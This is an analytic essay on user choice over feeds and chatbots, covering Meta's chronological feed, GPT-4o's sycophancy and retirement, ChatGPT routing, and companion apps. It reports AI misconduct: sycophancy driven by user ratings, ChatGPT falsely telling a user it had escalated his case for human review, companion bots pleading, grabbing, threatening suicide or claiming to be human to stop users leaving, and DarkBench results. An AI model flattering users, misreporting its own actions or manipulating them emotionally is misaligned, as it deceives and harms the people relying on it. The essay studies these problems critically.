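Pressing "Not interested" still left 89 of every 100 similar videos a volunteer would otherwise have seen. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is partly reasonable, since a person who rejects one video about knee surgery may be happy to see another. But it is a poor defence of a button whose label doesn't make clear how little it does. The figures are four years old, and YouTube may have changed the buttons since.

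A switch to a chronological feed avoids this problem because it replaces the ranking instead of just trying to influence it. Users can check that the switch works by looking at whether the newest post is at the top. It is harder to tell what the change does for them.

The largest experiment on this took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a random selection of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram, counting those who kept the usual feed. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers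 found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The drop in time spent supports the claim that Meta has a commercial reason to steer people away from chronological feeds. The other results are hard to reconcile with Bits of Freedom's summons, which blamed profiling for polarisation and the spread of low-quality information. However, three months is a short time to change anyone's politics. The comparison was also flawed because, as Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out, Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the usual feed probably showed less misinformation than normal.

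These results don't necessarily undermine the case for the switch, which doesn't depend on the chronological feed being better for people. Zenger told Jahangir that Bits of Freedom doesn't consider the profiled feed inherently bad and only wants users to be able to choose. Someone who wants to see friends' posts in order can get that from the chronological feed, even if it doesn't change their opinions. But people choosing a feed to get more reliable news would need to know that the chronological one may give them less of it, and they can't learn that from a menu with two labels.

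The experiment also can't predict how many people will choose the chronological feed, because the researchers assigned participants to it. There appear to be no public figures on how many Dutch users have switched since January 2026. In 2025 DLA Piper wondered whether users would all switch or stay with the profiled feed, and after Meta introduced the control, Fabbri was still asking whether people would use it. The Commission doesn't seem to know either, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research partly on how often people switch to a recommender system without profiling.

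It wouldn't be surprising if few people chose the chronological feed, since the profiled feed is still the default, and that wouldn't make the switch pointless. If 5% of Dutch Instagram users chose it, that would be 410,000 people whose choice Meta had previously cancelled every time they closed the app. A low figure would be more worrying if many people tried the feed and soon left, because they might have disliked it or it might still have lacked something they needed.

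Meta could probably measure how a lasting setting affects use of the chronological feed. Dutch users have had a lasting switch since January 2026, while Belgian users have not. The company could compare the share of users on the chronological feed in each country before the change, a month after it and a year after it. If the share rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, that would mean many people had wanted that feed all along and had grown tired of reselecting it.

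## ChatGPT and the removal of GPT-4o: who chooses the model

A lasting setting is useful only while the company still offers the option behind it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's list of models with a system that mostly chose the model for users. It removed GPT-4o, among others, which had been the default for most people. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days for paying customers, then retired it for good in February 2026. This dispute is harder to judge than the one over Meta's feeds, because GPT-4o had a record of flattering its users.

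### How user ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

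Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

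An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model. A user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a gushing one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The gushing answer wins once ratings make up more than a third, and at half it leads by 0.75 to 0.65.

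OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a test of whether people like a model can't show whether they like it for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, though its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and it released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the metrics are good.

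OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users had little chance of allowing for it. Someone who was told that weekend that their business plan was brilliant couldn't easily know that the praise reflected a change in the software rather than in the plan.

### The GPT-5 router

The old list of models had faults. It offered names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "very confusing mess". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that many people stayed with the default and never tried the stronger models.

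OpenAI meant GPT-5 to spare users from choosing a model. *Introducing GPT-5* presented it as one system, but it contained several models and a router, a program that decides which model answers. The *GPT-5 system card* outlines how the system worked.

1. The router assessed the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".
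2. It sent the question to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering.
3. Once a user reached their usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.
4. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models and which answers they preferred, and on measured correctness.

With the fourth step, switching models by hand gave the router feedback as well as overriding it. At launch, though, only paying users had a menu, which let them choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking. Other users could influence the router only through how they worded their prompts. The router also learned partly from what people preferred, as GPT-4o had in April. It could in principle learn to pick the more flattering of two models, though it could not make either model more flattering.

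Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as hard as building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's. Routing saves money because easy questions can go to cheaper models. Users who got a quick, shallow answer couldn't tell whether the router had misclassified the question or OpenAI was trying to save money, and some suspected the company of deceiving them.

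The removal of the old models caused the most anger. OpenAI allowed no transition period in ChatGPT, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Developers who used OpenAI's programming interface kept the old models. On 8 August Altman said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the Plus plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and that people could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. Hovering over the "Regenerate" button showed which model had answered, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, but few people would find this by chance.

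### Rerouting sensitive conversations

Users who chose GPT-4o from the restored menu could still get an answer from another model. On 2 September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's own tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

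Users noticed the switches later that month and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement on 28 September (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that OpenAI had started testing the system, that it worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. A user could therefore get a reply from GPT-4o, then one from another model, then one from GPT-4o again, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that this could happen unnoticed. The early September announcement had made the policy public, but users couldn't tell from it which of the replies they received had come from a different model.

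On 3 October OpenAI switched these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which it said now handled them as well as the reasoning model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of responses falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. This is a reason to think the replacement model was safer, but it doesn't measure how rerouting affected people who had deliberately chosen another model, some of whom were probably not in distress.

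False alarms are likely to be common even with a good detector, because acute distress is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages show it, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other 99,900. It then reroutes 1,089 messages, 999 of them false alarms. A novelist writing a funeral scene might trigger one. If only a single reply sounds different, a false alarm does little harm, and much less than missing someone in danger. But people rerouted by mistake still have a fair claim to know what happened and to be able to undo it.

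### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

Turley's assurance that ChatGPT would name the active model relied on the chatbot describing itself accurately. A case from May 2025 shows why this is a weak safeguard. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded a user called Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Withdrawing the April update had therefore not solved the problem. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

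When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that someone had to report the conversation to OpenAI. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it told him that his distress automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

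OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation. Brooks followed the usual advice for using chatbots and questioned a doubtful claim, but he could question only the chatbot that had made it.

He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, reporting severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, the team sent a first personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage what it remembered. When he objected, the team wrote about chatbots' tendency to make things up and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down rating is no substitute for a person reading a complaint. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also helped make GPT-4o sycophantic the month before.

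Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. That would help, but users shouldn't have to rely on the chatbot's word for some facts. The app could show the model's name beside each reply, taken from the routing record instead of generated text. A report button could return a case number from the support system, and Brooks would have known from the lack of one that nobody had received his report.

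### The retirement of GPT-4o and the current menu

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, after Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

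The 0.1% figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o. Free users could not select the model, so if the figure is a share of all users, that total includes many people who had no such choice. If one user in 20 could select it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could. That is still a small minority, and keeping an old model running costs money, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for ending it at some point. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers kept access until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

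Model choice has since become more orderly. In June 2026 OpenAI said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor's release. As of late November, the models users can choose depend on their plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Models in ordinary chats | How much thinking users can select |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go (low-cost) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Instant, or "Think" for harder questions |
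| Plus | The latest GPT-6 model available, or GPT-5.6 Sol | Instant, Medium or High |
| Pro, Business and Enterprise | The same, plus more powerful Pro models | Instant to Extra High, and Pro |

People who select "Latest" move to each new model automatically, while those who select GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay on it until OpenAI retires it. ChatGPT may still switch them to a different model when they reach a usage limit. OpenAI doesn't mention the rerouting of sensitive conversations in its guide to the menu, so readers can't tell whether the model they select will answer all their messages.

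OpenAI has largely removed automatic switching from ChatGPT's cheaper plans. In December 2025 it stopped sending free and Go users' harder questions to a reasoning model, saying that it wanted "to maximize choice". These users could still turn reasoning on from a menu. But their new default was the fastest and cheapest model in its series, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The change gave more control to users who knew about the menu, but the rest lost the router's help with hard questions, which OpenAI no longer had to pay for.

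### Was it paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, which Prunkl counts as a loss of agency. GPT-4o's defenders had ordinary reasons for wanting it. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on it for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. A software company seems unlikely to judge better than a writer which model helps with a story. The model that GPT-4o's defenders asked for in August was also not the April version, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

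Removing GPT-4o could hurt even people who relied on it too heavily. The technology ethicist Casey Fiesler agreed at the time that ChatGPT should be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but warned that people who already relied on it for such advice could experience its sudden removal as a painful loss.

The charge of paternalism fits the rerouting of sensitive conversations, which overrode the user's choice of model for the user's benefit. It fits the August change less well, because OpenAI presented that change as a simplification and seems to have overlooked GPT-4o's users more than tried to protect them.

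The opposing argument is that flattery weakens the usual reason for treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Someone who keeps going back to the same mechanic has probably noticed that the car runs. A chatbot that praises a bad plan interferes with that kind of learning, because it makes the user think better of both the plan and the chatbot. The user may then be just as satisfied as if the advice had been good. In the April test, for example, users liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days of its full release. OpenAI also admitted in the summer that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

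Brooks's attachment to ChatGPT failed Prunkl's test of critical reflection. During the episode, his use would have looked like enthusiasm, but he later reported it as psychological harm. Other users might learn how ratings had shaped the model, reflect on it and still want the model.

This argument shows that users' attachment to a sycophantic model is weak evidence that the model serves them. It doesn't show that the model harms them, or that everyone who liked GPT-4o liked it for the flattery. A company that wants to retire an expensive product could also use the argument to dismiss almost any complaint as a symptom of dependence. The argument applies to replacement models too. On 15 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved, adding small remarks such as "Good question". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but users' liking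 for the new version is still weak evidence that it serves them.

Overriding a user's choice of model is easiest to justify in a crisis, when acute distress can temporarily take away the person's ability to weigh reasons. It is much harder to justify removing a model from everyone, including a writer with a half-finished novel.

### Routing labels, notice and warnings

Several designs would have given users more control than OpenAI did, while still protecting some of them. One is visible routing, in which a notice beside the reply would explain that another model had answered because the message seemed to concern a sensitive subject, and would offer an answer from the selected model as well. The novelist could override a false alarm with one tap. The main objection is that a person in real danger could do the same, though they would at least have seen the safer reply first. OpenAI's approach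 of disclosing the model only when asked helps people who already suspect a switch.

Giving notice before removing a model is cheaper and solves a different problem. With 90 days' notice, people can finish a project, try the replacement or move to another service. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a further option, which lets workplaces switch on selected older models for a limited transition period. This could also work for individuals. Notice does little for people who want the old model's company rather than its output, since preparation can't give them an equivalent. It also doesn't reduce the old model's sycophancy during the notice period.

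A company could instead keep the model and warn people about it. The menu might say that GPT-4o tends to agree with users and is a poor choice for medical, financial or personal decisions. This respects the user's choice more than removal does, but it may not help much. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, labels didn't make AI-written arguments noticeably less persuasive. A user whom ChatGPT has called a genius for weeks may well decide that the warning doesn't apply to them. ChatGPT might also talk users out of any doubts the warning raises, as it did when Brooks had doubts without one.

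A warning might work better during a conversation than in a menu. If a user was about to act on the chatbot's advice, say by resigning from a job, the app could suggest asking a second model that had not seen the earlier praise. This would take little effort and, unlike a general caution, would give the user a second answer to compare. It would still need testing, because two models trained on similar ratings could easily make the same mistake.

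The most promising compromise may be to separate warmth from agreement. A friend can be affectionate and still say that a business plan will fail. In December 2025 OpenAI added controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. If these change only the tone, users can have much of what they missed in GPT-4o without the bad advice. An outside researcher could check this by giving the model the same flawed plans at every warmth setting and counting how often it points out the flaw. OpenAI has described the separation as an ongoing research challenge, so the controls may not yet achieve it.

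Such settings protect a preference only as long as the company keeps them. In March 2026 OpenAI removed one of its preset personalities, "Nerdy", to simplify the options, and moved everyone who had chosen it to the default.

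## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Subscribers missed GPT-4o partly for its warmth, which companion apps sell as their product. Their chatbots play a friend, partner or mentor, and users can usually choose the character's looks, age and life story. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) reports that the number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. People use them for reasons besides loneliness. In a survey of 404 regular users cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots.

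Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most of them benefit from longer chats. Rauh and colleagues examined five popular apps and found dark patterns in all of them. One, HiWaifu, plays a full-screen video ad whenever the user opens a chat and suggests similar characters whenever they close one.

People leave most apps without saying so, but some users of companion apps say goodbye first, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was over half in the longest conversations. A company that wants to keep people talking can therefore act when they say goodbye, and it gets this signal most often from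 its most engaged users.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The paper calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics.

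| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The character mentions a selfie it took today and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
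| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

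A companion app can let users leave when they say goodbye, as Flourish's chatbot did. This may be because Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, but one app is too little evidence to be sure.

The audit also can't show that anyone at the other five companies asked for these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. A character might grab someone's arm because its creator wanted a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned. The companies could still stop it because they run the software, and they profit from the extra time users spend.

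### What people did next

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Participants then had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five tactics, worded as in the audit, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read either one of the same five tactics or "Okay. That's all for now", a more neutral goodbye than Jessie's. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app or to speak badly of it. The table covers both experiments.

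| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) | Would speak badly of it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

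Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. The paper describes the largest effect as 14 times as many messages, although the averages it reports give nearly 16. Both multiples make the increase sound bigger than it was, because hardly anyone wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Some of that effect comes from the wording, since people have to write back to find out what the one thing is. But if the tactic kept working, which nobody has tested, 82 seconds a day would add up to about eight hours a year.

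Participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the extra time and messages after the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with short, irritated answers. One participant, told that Jessie existed solely for them, wrote that they were leaving and "you're going to stop existing lol". Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite about it, including a participant who responded to Jessie grabbing their arm by offering to talk again after eight that evening.

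A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The "one more thing" line worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and barely changed enjoyment.

Guilt didn't explain any of the effect in the first experiment either, but a 15-minute chat with a stranger is a poor test of guilt. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, some users felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or starting a relationship offline.

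The last two columns of the table ought to worry regulators more than companies. De Freitas and colleagues warn that manipulation can drive away customers and damage a firm's reputation, and people did say they would leave over needy or forceful replies. But for "one more thing", the reply that kept people longest, neither rating differed significantly from the ordinary farewell, even though people noticed that it was more manipulative. These are stated intentions about an imaginary product, so real customers may behave differently. If they don't, market pressure will push companies away from needy or forceful replies and towards "one more thing".

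### Relationships that last for months

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people who had used their chatbot for much longer than 15 minutes. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some participants used companion apps and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

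These people also described pressure at times other than the goodbye. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay. When a third tried to leave a possessive character on Character.ai, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a novel the participant hadn't read.

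Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns. They "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Besides farewells, the category would include the paid reconciliation and the weeping mascot from the first section, which appeals to the same impulse without any AI. These designs are hard to spot from outside because spending an evening making up with a partner is normal in a relationship, and only the payment screen shows who benefits.

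Interviews with 16 people can show that something happens, but not how often. The suicide threat is worth knowing about even if it occurred only once, and a survey with fixed questions would probably have missed the link between arguments and payment. But if one person in a random sample of 16 reports a problem, the true rate among all users could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 30%. This sample wasn't random, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. They also saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share.

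Six of the 16 participants had ended the relationship. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same interviews, describes a participant who stopped needing his companion when his exams were over.

### Testing the models for dark patterns

Interviews and app audits are slow, and companies change their models every few months. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is quicker to repeat. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote example prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into bad behaviour, had language models produce more of them, and put all 660 to 14 models. Three of the 14 models also judged all the answers, including their own, and human experts reviewed samples. The test covers six categories:

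- User retention means trying to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of answers to the prompts for that category.
- Sneaking means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked to have summarised or rephrased (79%).
- Harmful generation means producing dangerous or misleading content on request (55%).
- Anthropomorphisation means suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings (35%).
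- Brand bias means favouring the developer's own products (29%).
- Sycophancy means reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly (13%).

The average was 48%, and models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so ordinary users would not encounter it at these rates. Harmful generation also fits poorly with the other categories, because a chatbot that helps someone write misinformation is doing what its user wants.

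All of these models are now old. *DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, tested nearly 40 newer ones, mostly from 2025, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. User retention was again among the worst results, at 75.2% in English, while anthropomorphisation was down to 2.1%. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so comparing their results doesn't reliably show whether models have improved on either measure. GPT-4o, which was included in both, scored 84% for user retention on the first and 36% on the second.

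Neither benchmark measures what De Freitas and colleagues measured. Each prompt gets a single answer, so there is no conversation to leave, and the tests run on the underlying model without the character and instructions that a companion app adds. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Its criteria for emotional dependence include whether a model asks the user to come back and whether it undermines their other relationships, and it scores models separately for adults and teenagers. The best way for an inspector to check how an app handles goodbyes is still to open it, chat for a while and say goodbye.

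### What New York and California require

New York and California were among the first American states to pass laws on companion chatbots. Both laws mainly require operators to tell users that the companion is an AI and to respond to users in crisis.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Notice that the companion is not human | To all users, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day is enough) | To adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; always to known minors |
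| Reminder during long use | Every three hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Users who mention suicide or self-harm | The app must detect this and refer them to crisis services | The operator must refer them to crisis services and publish its protocol |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

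Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that New York users have no right to sue. Californians can sue only if they show an actual injury, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*, which would be hard if a chatbot had merely kept them talking for 82 seconds. New York doesn't require companies to report, and California requires it only from July 2027, so neither law has yet produced figures on how well it works.

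A right to sue is also worth less against a company that can't pay. Character.ai, which families have sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. A court approved the rules for bidding on 4 November. The service has kept running, but users may lose their companions if it closes.

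Neither law regulates how a companion may answer a goodbye, according to lawyers' summaries. California came close with a July 2025 draft that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* analysis. Summaries of the final law list no such duty. The draft's phrase would have been hard to enforce without a definition, though the six tactics from the audit would have been a reasonable start.

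### Asking a companion whether it is human

A year after New York's law took effect, some companions still claimed to be human. In early November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on five services whether they were human. Pi said it was an AI. On Nastia, one character said it was "not quite human" and another said it was "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi companion said it definitely thought it was human, a time traveller on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human, and two characters on Character.ai, including Oscar Wilde, said yes.

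These answers don't prove that anyone broke the law. Phillips works in Britain, where neither statute applies, and a notice may have appeared elsewhere on the screen. The chatbot was also playing Oscar Wilde, and few people would have believed it. But the New York law only requires the operator to give a notice at set times, so it seems to allow a character to insist it is human beneath a banner reading "you are not talking to a human."

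A user who asks whether a character is an AI may be playing along or may really want to know, and the software can't always distinguish the two. The app could handle both cases by letting the character reply in its own voice and showing a fixed line underneath that identifies it as an AI. Like the model name shown beside each ChatGPT reply, that line would not depend on generated text.

### Can a reminder help people who already know?

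Most adults who use these apps know that they are talking to software. De Freitas and colleagues told the participants in their experiments that they were too, and the tactics still worked. One man Chen and Hiniker interviewed had sent his companion photographs of his bad staff meals, and it answered that it wished it could cook for him. He said he knew she was virtual, and that she knew it too, but he was still "deeply, deeply moved".

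Reminding users that a companion is an AI corrects a false belief, but the farewell tactics mostly work without that belief. People can be curious about "one more thing" whether a person or a machine offers it, and they seem to stay polite with machines out of habit. The reminder also comes at the wrong time. Someone in New York who opens the app at 8 a.m. and says goodnight at 11 p.m., after a half-hour chat, may have seen the day's only notice 15 hours earlier.

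Guilt about leaving is a better target for a notice. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world, and concluded from its promise that "he probably really did love me". She knew it was an AI but wrongly believed it had feelings, and a notice that it isn't human doesn't address that belief. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, recommends telling people that the chatbot has no feelings or experiences and can't replace human care. A line such as "this character does not get lonely while you are away" might make it easier to leave, but it would need testing on people in long relationships with their companions, because some could find it cruel.

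Regulating the reply would be simpler. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, and a rule could require them to do the same when a user ends a chat, by saying goodbye without asking or offering anything. Repeating the audit would be a fairly easy way to check compliance. Many users close the app without a farewell, so the rule would also have to cover notifications. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her AI companion messaged her to ask why she was with someone else.

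### Comfort and ordinary warmth

Defenders of companion apps can point out that the apps comfort lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues, who named the farewell tactics, had earlier found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Some teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used romantic chats as practice, and one said this gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

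Other evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some studies that link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence, and others that found no measurable effect. Lonely people may simply use the apps more, so the first group of studies doesn't show that the apps cause harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming, which counts against the claim that companions are inherently addictive. But even a companion that is good for someone shouldn't keep them from ending a conversation.

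The second defence is that sadness at parting is ordinary warmth. Friends do say "leaving already?", and users who want a lifelike companion might be disappointed by one that never did. This is a fair objection to counting premature-exit replies, the largest category in the audit. But even if all of them were harmless, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps would still contain another tactic. It is also hard to call "one more thing" warmth when a language model, unlike a friend, makes the thing up after you have agreed to stay.

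The experiments suggest that companion apps shouldn't answer a goodbye with something the user has to deal with before leaving, such as a question, a plea or a secret. Jessie's ordinary farewell was warm, telling people to take care and wishing them a calm and peaceful day, and they left after 16 seconds on average. The replies that kept people longer didn't make them enjoy the conversation more, and most of those who wrote back were still trying to leave.

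No one has tested a reply that is sad but asks for nothing, such as "I'll miss you, sleep well". It would probably have little effect on someone who had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier. It could affect someone more if they were like the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had decided to delete her app after an exam and began to doubt the decision when she said goodbye. When she logged in several years later to look up her old chats for the researchers, her companion said it had missed her.

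## Claude conversations that weakened users' own judgement

A companion app pressures people when it pleads with them to stay, but people can also hand over their judgement to a chatbot without any pressure, by asking it what to think or do and accepting the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors worked elsewhere.

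### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- Beliefs: an AI leads the person to think the forest is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there.
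- Value judgements: the person knows about the species, but the AI's influence makes them put the economy first without noticing the change.
- Actions: the person wants to protect the forest but is short of time, and submits an AI-written public comment that doesn't express their view.

Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. On this definition, people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS are no worse off, but someone who can no longer work out what they want to say to their brother would be. Deferring to an expert doesn't necessarily count either, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

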